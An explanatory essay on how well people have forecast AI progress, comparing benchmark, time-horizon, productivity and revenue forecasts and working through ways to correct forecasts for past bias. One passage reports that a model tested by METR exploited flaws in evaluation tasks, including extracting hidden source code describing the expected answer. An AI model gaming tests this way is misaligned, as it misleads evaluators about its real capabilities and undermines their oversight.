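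The panel's members do change their minds. In the spring of 2026, the Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who were more cautious than the experts in 2022, moved further. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

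### Correcting the same error twice

A forecast that already allows for a past error should not be corrected for it again. The participant in the 2022 tournament who took the MATH miss as a warning quoted the figures, "50.3% accuracy vs. 12.7% predicted", and others had probably allowed for the miss too. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%. Adding Hypermind's error of 37.6 points would raise it to almost 118%, above the test's maximum score of 100%.

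The Hypermind crowd could have adjusted its forecasts in the summer of 2022, but did so on only one of the two language benchmarks. On MMLU, its error grew from +10.4 points to +13.9. Adding the first error to the second forecast would have reduced the second error to 3.5 points.

On MATH, the same correction would have made the forecast worse. The record was already 50.3%, so any sensible new forecast was at least that high. Adding 37.6 points would have raised it to at least 87.9%, which is at least 18 points above the actual result of 69.6%. The range of the crowd's uncorrected forecast included the actual result.

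The effect of correcting a new forecast for an old bias depends on λ, the share of that bias that remains in the new forecast. If the old bias was *B*, the new forecast will on average be too low by λ*B*, and adding the full *B* will leave an average error of (λ − 1)*B*. The correction removes the error if λ is 1, but makes the forecast too high by *B* if λ is 0. For Hypermind's second MMLU forecast, λ was about 1.3, since the error had grown. For MATH, it was evidently much lower.

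Nobody can observe λ before the outcome is known, which is when it matters. Written explanations can offer a hint, as the participant's note about MATH did, but most forecasters don't leave any. The FrontierMath medians show why guessing λ is risky. Someone who knew about the 30-point miss in the early forecasts and added 30 points to the later median would have predicted about 81%, twice the actual result.

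### The economists' test

Economists have a standard test of whether forecasters are using what their past errors could teach them. They call a forecaster efficient if nothing she knew when she made a forecast predicts its error. Her own past errors are among the things she knew, so they should not predict it either. The simplest version of the test takes pairs of successive errors and fits a line through them:

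new error = *a* + *b* × old error + surprise

For an efficient forecaster, *a* and *b* are both zero, and adding any multiple of the old error to her forecasts only makes them noisier. A positive *a* means she underestimates by some constant amount whatever happened last time. A positive *b* means big underestimates tend to follow big underestimates, because she hasn't adjusted enough. If *b* is negative, she adjusts too much, and overestimates tend to follow underestimates.

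Hypermind's MMLU errors suggest a positive *b*, and the FrontierMath medians suggest a negative one. But estimating *b* requires forecasts made after the forecaster knew the earlier error, which rules out the four MATH forecasts that the Hypermind crowd made together in 2021.

There is also very little data. When the true *b* is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. A forecaster with a result every year from 2022 to 2026 would have four pairs and a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to distinguish someone who repeats half of her last error from someone who repeats none of it. Adding benchmarks to each round helps only a little, because errors on different benchmarks are not independent.

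Past errors are also harder to correct for when benchmark scores rise in leaps. Suppose a score rises by 5 points in nine years out of ten and by 45 points in the tenth. The right median forecast is a rise of 5 points every year. That forecast is too low by 4 points on average, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. If she adds 4 points to every forecast to correct for this, her average miss grows from 4 points to 7.2. An average error above zero is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster who reports medians has made a mistake, and Minerva and o3 are reasons not to assume that AI progress is smooth.

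Revisions allow a quicker test for bias because they arrive long before outcomes do. A forecaster who expects to be more bullish in six months should be more bullish now, so an efficient forecaster's revisions should go up about as often as down. Cotra revised her software forecast upward within weeks, and the panel raised its view of AI's importance over nine months, but neither is a pattern yet. If the panel's answers to repeated questions keep moving the same way, that will be good evidence of bias years before the outcomes for 2040 are known.

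### Why the survey did better than the tournaments

The AI Digest respondents may have done better than the 2021 and 2022 forecasters because people had learned, because the survey attracted different people, or because AI progress came closer to the pace people already expected. Each explanation would call for a different treatment of the next forecast.

The case that forecasters learned from their errors is strongest where the crowd stayed roughly the same. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH but not on MMLU, which suggests that they had learned something about competition mathematics without concluding that their forecasts in general were too low. Some respondents to the 2025 survey did draw a general lesson from the history of benchmarks. They argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb, so they forecast scores near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which was too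 high. If learning explains the improvement, the old bias is largely gone from the new forecasts, and any correction should leave it out.

The two groups of forecasters had different expectations. The survey's median respondent expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030. The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, even though its definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet. The panel had at least as much opportunity to learn from the earlier errors, yet its forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was still far too low. This is evidence against learning being the full explanation, although the two groups answered different questions.

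Yet belief in rapid progress did not make the survey's respondents accurate. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later. Staff of the AI Futures Project, known for expecting very fast progress, placed 10th, 16th and 41st, and lost the most ground to others by overpredicting scores on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Following the field closely may have mattered more, since subscribers to an AI newsletter are likely to know the current scores. If the errors changed because different people were forecasting, forecasts from panels of experts and superforecasters still need correcting for the old bias, while those from the survey's respondents need little or no correction.

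A change in pace is the hardest explanation to rule out. Someone who expects the same rapid progress every year will overestimate progress in a slow year and underestimate it in a fast one. Cotra's record fits this fairly well, since she was too bullish for 2025 and too cautious about software in 2026, and her method does not seem to have changed much in between. Bold forecasts can overshoot. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast development. If pace explains the small errors of 2025, they are a poor guide to the next year, and forecasters will underestimate progress again whenever it speeds up.

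The survey also had two unrelated advantages. Its forecasts ran about a year ahead, whereas the 2022 tournament's ran two years or more, and they had less room to be too low. Because scores can't exceed 100%, its median of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could be at most 12 points below the result, while a forecast of 12.7% on MATH could have been 87 points too low.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need the same people to answer the same kinds of questions for several years. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion, and how useful AI is to people who work with it. The survey closed on January 25, 2026, and no interim results appear to have come out.

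On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a betting market based on one of its questions, traders at one point gave a 53% chance that time horizons would double in less than four months and only a 5% chance that doubling would take more than seven. They were betting on faster growth than from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year.

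## How the bias differs between exams, agentic tasks and practical effects

Most of the forecasting errors described so far concern tests with an answer key. Governments and AI companies care more about whether AI can complete long tasks and what happens when people use it. Forecasters have made different, and sometimes opposite, mistakes about those questions.

### The 69 Metaculus questions

The broadest comparison comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Its 111 questions covered forecasts from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) examined whether the crowd tended to err in one direction in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

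For each question, he found where the outcome fell, as a percentile, in the crowd's final distribution. On some questions, a lower number means faster progress, as with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. He reversed the scale on those questions so a high percentile always meant the crowd had underestimated progress.

Prieto compared the spread of these percentiles with the even spread expected of a well-calibrated crowd. He used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two, and found no evidence of bias. But with 69 questions, the gap has to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a modest bias.

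When he separated the questions by subject, biases appeared.

| Category | Example | Crowd's forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Performance of the best graphics chip per dollar | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

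To check whether these differences were due to chance, Prieto calculated a 95% confidence interval for each category's average percentile. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or publications, and overlapped with that for economic indicators by only 2 points. He also ran a regression with benchmarks as the baseline, and the other three categories were all significantly lower. Both methods treat the questions as independent, which makes the differences look somewhat more certain than they are.

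The lack of bias in the pooled result therefore depended on the mix of questions. If 23 benchmark questions had an average percentile of 64 and the other 46 questions an average of 43, the overall average would be 50. A forecaster who relied on that average would make no correction, and her forecasts would stay too low on benchmarks and too high on the other questions. If the organizers had asked more benchmark questions, the same crowd would have seemed to underestimate AI progress in general.

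None of the largest errors came from a paper that appeared just before the deadline, whereas the 2022 MATH miss did. The overestimates were also large. When the crowd expected too much, the result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only one in five results below the median would fall below the 10th percentile.

These results don't show that the crowd overestimated AI's usefulness. One of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto notes that those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and that some of the best have no graphics chips. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT, when few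 people were using AI at work.

### Time horizons

Time horizons are closer to practical work. METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on more than a hundred of these tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success.

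In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast about 3.5 hours by the end of the year, which looked too low almost immediately. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May, already above the general public's median forecast of 3 hours, collected by the Forecasting Research Institute.

The growth rate implied by the median expert's forecast suggests that it matched the long-run trend but missed the recent acceleration. Going from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours on December 31 means doubling about every 216 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time for the 50% horizon at about 210 days, but says it had fallen to about 135 days in 2025. At that faster pace, the 80% record would reach about 5.5 hours by the end of 2026.

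METR's latest measurements, published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a new set of tasks, some much longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

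The one-week figure is probably a 50% horizon, so it has to be converted to an 80% horizon to compare it with the panel's forecast. In early 2026, the best 50% horizon was about eight times the best 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. Another estimate assumes the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, which would put it over 10 hours now. Both estimates are rough, but well above the panel's medians.

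Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives two pace multipliers for the 80% horizon. Actual progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the model behind *AI 2027*, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The first multiplier implies that no correction is needed, while the second suggests that the forecast was much too fast.

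Errors in time horizons are easier to interpret when expressed as growth rates than as hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR's human times are all too long, for instance, the starting and final horizons will both be too long, but the growth between them will be about right.

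Even growth rates may not carry over from short tasks to long ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who was off by one doubling on short tasks shouldn't assume that one doubling is the right correction for long ones.

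When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon, and therefore the error of any forecast of it, depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts to cheat.

### Trials of AI coding tools

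The best-known overestimate of AI's usefulness comes from a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, as Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) reports.

The developers' forecast error for time saved was −43 points, larger than any benchmark error in the 2025 survey, and they were wrong even about whether AI would help them. However, the trial covered one kind of worker using the tools of early 2025, so it can't show whether people overestimate AI's usefulness in other jobs or with later models.

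METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once.

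In a newer pilot, METR avoided the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether developers still expect too much from these tools, but it does suggest that a result from early 2025 goes out of date quickly.

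Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research have also changed from looking too high to looking too low. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026, and early that year the AI Futures Project judged that progress was behind the scenario. In November, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this pace several months ahead of the scenario.

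METR's figure covers all causes of faster progress, and METR attributes only part of the acceleration, though probably most of it, to AI doing research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, anyone who lowered their forecasts at the start of the year because AI seemed to be helping researchers less than expected would probably regret it now.

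### Revenue in 2025

Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median respondent to the 2025 AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to twelve months.

Some respondents may have forecast total sales for 2025 instead of annualized revenue, which would give a lower number because revenue was growing all year. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two clearly referred to the full year. The survey also gave the starting figure in annualized terms, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have produced an annualized forecast.

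The starting figure is a bigger problem. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure can't explain the whole underestimate.

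How much of the miss the outdated starting figure explains depends on whether respondents noticed its date. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure in the survey. If respondents thought that figure was current, the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. If they allowed for growth over the sixteen months from August 2024, they expected revenue to multiply by about 2.5 each year. Starting from $6.4 billion, that rate again gives $16 billion, so the outdated figure explains none of the miss.

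The second reading fits the written explanations a little better, since 2.5 falls within the range many respondents mentioned. On either reading, respondents expected much less growth than the 4.8-fold increase that occurred. But correcting the next revenue forecast for this miss would mean raising it by about 40% on the first reading and about 90% on the second.

### Why the errors differ

AI companies can train their models toward a fixed test. Some employ people specifically to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot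 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites an example from METR's November update, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Companies train toward benchmarks, which explains why AI improves faster on exams than in much of ordinary work. This doesn't by itself explain a forecast error, because forecasters who know about it can allow for it, or even allow too much. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave it as a reason to expect rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified, and their median forecast was 7 points too high. It probably contributed more to the errors of 2021, when fewer forecasters had seen how quickly benchmark scores could rise.

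Forecasts of scores near a benchmark's maximum can easily be too high, because some problems may be faulty and others may be too hard for every model. Epoch AI found that the many models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems. The survey's median forecast for the best single model was 88%. Revenue has no such ceiling, so a forecaster who underestimates its growth can be off by a factor of two within a year.

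Long tasks require reliability, which a headline figure may not show. If an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work and completes 12-hour tasks half the time, it will complete 4-hour tasks about 80% of the time, but 99% only of tasks that take about 10 minutes. Real models' success rates fall even faster at first as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, but the best 80% horizon in April was only 1.5 hours.

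Ordinary work is less tidy than METR's tasks. The human completion times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from people who know little about the project and are slower than someone already familiar with it. Models also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Anyone who used METR's chart to forecast what AI would do in a real office would have expected far too much. Part of the gap comes from misapplying the chart, which was never a forecast of office work.

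When AI speeds up one step of an organization's work, other steps can limit the gain in output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output, because with AI agents more of the code needed revision and colleagues took longer to review it. A forecaster who correctly predicted the speedup in coding could still overestimate the increase in software output.

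Revenue can grow despite these delays, because it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but it didn't, and many of those invited to the second refused to work without it. People like them will buy AI subscriptions whether or not AI measurably saves them time. High revenue is good evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that AI is raising output.

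### Benchmarks underestimated, usefulness overestimated?

A common summary of the record is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly thinks that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but become useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, though it notes that revenue may be a counterexample.

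The first half of the summary fits the tournaments of 2021 and 2022 and the benchmark questions on Metaculus. It fits less well in 2025, when the survey respondents' forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks and too high on a third. The second half has weaker support. The five forecasts below all concern practical effects in 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
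| Effect of AI on developers' task times | 24% shorter | 19% longer | Too high |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| OpenAI's revenue, in *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation, in *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
| Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

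Only the first row measures usefulness directly. Public concern is a reaction to AI, and a company's valuation depends on investors' expectations. The two revenue forecasts overlap because the combined figure includes OpenAI's sales. That leaves one clear overestimate of usefulness and one clear underestimate of demand, which is too little evidence to establish a general bias in either direction.

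Tests of AI on real work can't reveal a bias in forecasts unless there are forecasts to compare with the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees. This is evidence that current AI is limited, but people overestimated its usefulness only if they had predicted that the models would pass.

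Forecasts should therefore not be corrected on the basis of the summary alone. A developer in METR's first trial who had learned from the MATH result to expect more of AI would have predicted a saving of more than 24% and been even further off. A respondent to the 2025 survey who had known about the trial and lowered her revenue forecast in response would also have made her forecast less accurate.

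## Ways to calculate a correction

A forecaster with a record of past errors on similar questions still has to decide how to calculate a correction from them. She can express the errors in points, odds or percentiles, or as a ratio of speeds, and each choice produces a different corrected forecast.

### An example forecast

We can compare the methods using the hypothetical forecaster whose five benchmark errors averaged +10 points. For each forecast, we also need the benchmark score when she made it and the percentile of her distribution at which the outcome fell.

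| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 52% | +12 | 90th |
| B | 35% | 55% | 58% | +3 | 60th |
| C | 36% | 62% | 78% | +16 | 93rd |
| D | 20% | 30% | 34% | +4 | 75th |
| E | 46% | 70% | 85% | +15 | 95th |

She now forecasts next year's best score on a sixth benchmark, F, where the record is 50%. Her median is 80%, her 10th percentile is 62% and her 90th percentile is 92%.

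### Adding the average error

The simplest correction needs only the old forecasts and their outcomes:

corrected forecast = new forecast + average past error

Her median for F rises from 80% to 90%. The whole distribution moves up with it, so her 90th percentile becomes 102%, an impossible score. If she caps the distribution at 100%, she gives a perfect score a probability of more than 10%, which is more than she ever thought likely.

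The formula also doesn't account for how far ahead she is forecasting. If she expected F to rise from 50% to 53% in the next month, adding 10 points would give 63%, even though a month leaves little time for AI progress to exceed her expectations.

Using the median past error instead of the average reduces the effect of one extreme miss, but not by much when there are few benchmarks. In Hypermind's first round, the median error was +6.4 points, a little over half the average. If Google had published Minerva a day later, the median would have been about −0.8, so even with the median, the sign of the correction depended on one release date.

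### Adding the average error in log-odds

To keep corrected scores below 100%, a forecaster can work with odds. A score of 80% means four problems solved for every one missed, so its odds are 4. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

*L*(*p*) = ln(*p* / (100 − *p*))

She converts each old forecast and outcome to log-odds, averages the differences, adds that average to the log-odds of the new forecast, and converts back to a percentage. Her five errors average 0.49 in log-odds, so the correction multiplies the odds by 1.63. Her median for F rises from 80% (odds of 4) to 86.7% (odds of about 6.5), and her 90th percentile rises only from 92% to 94.9%.

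Correcting in percentage points and correcting in log-odds give more different results when the error is large. Adding Hypermind's 37.6-point MATH error to the AI experts' forecast of 80% gives almost 118%. Adding the same error in log-odds gives 96.5%.

This method fails when the real ceiling is below 100%, as on a benchmark with faulty problems. If nobody can score above 90% on F, the ratio should be *p* / (90 − *p*), and multiplying it by 1.63 gives a median of 83.6%. A forecaster rarely knows the true ceiling in advance. A few benchmarks that AI has barely begun to solve can also dominate the average, because a forecast of 1% and an outcome of 3% are further apart in log-odds than 70% and 85%. Quantities without a maximum, such as revenue or time horizons, have no odds to calculate, but an ordinary logarithm works for them and makes the correction a percentage increase.

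Forecasters also correct probabilities of events on the log-odds scale. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built on language models, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 50%, for example 60% for an event that deserves 85%. The system corrects this with Platt scaling, which replaces the log-odds *L* with *a* + *bL*, where *a* and *b* are fitted to past results. When *a* is 0, a *b* above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%.

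Correcting for underestimated progress requires a positive *a* instead, and adjusting *b* by mistake can make a forecast worse. The superforecasters gave an olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance. Setting *b* to 1.5 would have cut that to about 0.4%, whereas a value of *a* that doubled the odds would have raised it to 4.5%.

### Recalibrating the percentiles

Another approach leaves the size of past errors aside and looks only at how surprising they were to the forecaster. Let *G*(*u*) be the share of past outcomes that fell at or below her percentile *u*. Then, for any score *x*:

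corrected probability of *x* or less = *G*(original probability of *x* or less)

The middle one of her five outcomes landed at her 90th percentile instead of her 50th. Her new median for F is therefore 92%, the score at her old 90th percentile.

Applied literally to five outcomes, the formula gives no chance to any score below her old 60th percentile for F, because none of the five fell below her 60th percentile. That is absurd, and a smooth curve avoids it. A simple one is *G*(*u*) = *u*^*k*, where *k* = 6.6 turns the old 90th percentile into the new median. The new 10th percentile is then roughly her old 70th, and the new 90th is roughly her old 98th. If her old 70th and 98th percentiles were scores of 85% and 97%, those scores are the new 10th and 90th percentiles.

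The correction also depends on the choice of curve. Fitting *k* to all five percentiles by maximum likelihood, instead of only to the middle one, gives *k* = 4.9 and puts the new median at the old 87th percentile.

Of the four methods, only recalibration can widen a range that was too narrow. If past outcomes had fallen at both extremes, *G* would have moved probability from the middle of the distribution toward both ends. But it can't add probability to outcomes that the forecaster gave none. Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution could be, and recalibration could not have recovered the scores that the cap excluded. The method also relies on the far tail of each new forecast, and few people think hard about the difference between their 95th and 98th percentiles.

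### Multiplying the expected gain

The pace multiplier compares how far scores rose with how far the forecaster expected them to rise. Over the five benchmarks she expected gains that add up to 100 points, and the actual gains add up to 150, so her multiplier is 1.5. To correct a new score, she applies it to the gain alone:

corrected forecast = current score + multiplier × (new forecast − current score)

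For F she expected a gain of 30 points. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 45 points and raises the median to 95%. This solves the problem of the one-month forecast, since an expected gain of 3 points becomes 4.5. However, it can push forecasts above 100%, and her 90th percentile becomes 113%. Measuring all the gains in log-odds first keeps the forecasts below 100%. The multiplier is then about 1.56, and the corrected median is about 90%.

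The multiplier is the actual gain divided by the expected gain, so it is very sensitive to the starting score. On Cybench, AI gained 47 points from the outdated record of 35% in the 2025 survey, against an expected 27, which gives a multiplier of 1.7. From the true record of 45%, it gained 37 points against an expected 17, which gives a multiplier of 2.2. If respondents were instead predicting a 27-point rise from the true record, whatever it was, the multiplier is 37 divided by 27, or 1.4.

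The multiplier is useless when the expected gain is very small. A forecaster who expects a gain of 1 point and sees 6 gets a multiplier of 6, which nobody should apply to a forecast gain of 30 points.

### Why the answers differ

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62% | 80% | 92% |
| Add the average error | 72% | 90% | 102% |
| Add the average error in log-odds | 73% | 87% | 95% |
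| Recalibrate the percentiles | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Multiply the expected gain | 68% | 95% | 113% |

The corrected medians range from 87% to 95%, so AI would still get 5% to 13% of the problems wrong.

All four corrections use the same five outcomes, but each assumes that a different quantity stays constant across benchmarks. The multiplier gives a larger correction than simple addition because the forecaster expected F to rise by 30 points, compared with an average expected gain of 20 on the old benchmarks. The log-odds method gives a smaller one because 80% is close to the ceiling. Recalibration gives a narrow range near the top because her past outcomes were all in the upper half of her distributions.

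With a real record, she could check which quantity has been steadiest. In this invented record it is the multiplier, since four of the five benchmarks have values between 1.4 and 1.63, while the errors range from 3 to 16 points. Five benchmarks are a small sample for this check. Whether any of these corrections makes the next forecast more accurate depends on how much of the old bias remains in that forecast.

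### Correcting a date

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level need a correction in time. The pace multiplier provides one:

corrected wait = forecast wait / multiplier

Suppose a forecaster's median for a milestone is December 2030, four years away, and her multiplier is 1.5. Four divided by 1.5 is about 2.7, so the corrected median is August 2029. If she is right about how much progress the milestone requires, but AI progresses 1.5 times as fast as she expected, reaching it will take two thirds of the time.

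Dividing every waiting time in her distribution by 1.5 shortens the long waits by more years than the short ones. If her 10th percentile was 1.5 years away and her 90th was 12, they become 1 and 8. This doesn't change any probability she gave to "never", although a forecaster who has underestimated AI for years may well have overestimated that probability.

The alternative is to subtract the average past error in years, but this gives impossible dates when the forecast wait is shorter than the error. The Hypermind crowd expected MATH scores to pass 50% about three years later than they did. Subtracting three years from a forecast wait of four years leaves one year, but subtracting it from a forecast wait of two years puts the milestone in the past.

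The result depends heavily on which forecasting record is used to calculate the multiplier. On the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the 2025 survey, the total gain was about 1.2 times what the median respondents expected, which shortens a four-year forecast to 3.3 years. On MATH and MMLU in Hypermind's first round, the total gain was about 4.7 times the expected gain, which shortens the same forecast to ten months.

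### Converting points into months

Most of the recorded errors are in scores, so a forecaster who wants to correct dates has to convert them into errors in time. She can do this by taking the date when she expected AI to reach the score it did and subtracting the date when AI reached it.

If a forecast has a steady slope, dividing its error in points by the expected gain per year converts the error into time. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OSWorld scores to rise by 35.5 points in about a year, and their error was 12.6 points, so AI was roughly four months ahead of their forecast. On Cybench they expected a gain of 27 points and were off by 20, which puts AI about nine months ahead. The Cybench error was 1.6 times as large as the OSWorld error in points, but about twice as large in time.

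When the forecast path curves, dividing the error by a single year's slope can give the wrong number of years. The crowd's 2021 forecasts for MATH rose by 8.3 points from June 2022 to June 2023, but by 21 points from June 2024 to June 2025. Dividing the error of 37.6 points by the first year's slope gives about four and a half years. The correct figure is a little under three years, which is how long after June 2022 the crowd's forecasts reach the actual score of 50.3%.

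Even with the right figure, the multiplier depends on whether progress is measured in time or in points. In September 2021 the crowd expected a score of 50% to take about 3.75 years. It took ten months, so progress measured in time was 4.5 times as fast as expected. Measured in points gained by June 2022, it was 7.5 times as fast. The two multipliers would agree only if the expected and actual paths were both straight lines. Converting a score into time also stops working near the maximum score, because a forecast path that levels off at 95% may never reach the score being converted.

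### The AI 2027 scenario, graded and stretched

One group of forecasters has publicly corrected its own work in this way. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave numbers and dates for its scenario, including full automation of coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, described the method in four steps: write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and if they are, measure their speed and adjust the rest of the trajectory to match.

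In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This was a correction in the opposite direction from the ones so far, since a multiplier below 1 makes the remaining dates later. The formula measures from the scenario's publication, in early April 2025, or 2025.25 in decimal years:

stretched date = 2025.25 + (original date − 2025.25) / pace

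In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events set in January 2027 would happen in December 2027, and those set at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also accounted for the growth of training compute and research staff, which they expected to slow down. Including this slowdown in their forecasting model moved the predicted period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Stretching the timeline by a single multiplier leaves out the slowdown because it assumes that the pace will stay constant.

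### How the weights move the grade

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 65% by combining the predictions within each category and then averaging across categories. The categories included AI companies' revenue and valuations, time horizons for coding, computing power, and uplift, which here means how much AI speeds up software research. Different ways of averaging gave results between 58% and 66%.

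Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher than the grade based on categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven were at exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53% to give a mean of 75%. Giving computing power a fifth of the weight, instead of nearly half, would then lower the mean to about 62%. The two authors preferred categories because they consider computing power less informative about AI progress than direct measures of what AI can do. That view is reasonable, but it is a judgment about what matters, and it lowered the grade by about 10 points.

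Other judgments would move it much further. A post on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the scenario, and uplift scored only 17%. The stretching formula shows how each choice would change the scenario's January 2027 date.

| What counts toward the grade | Pace | January 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift alone | 17% | Mid-2035 |
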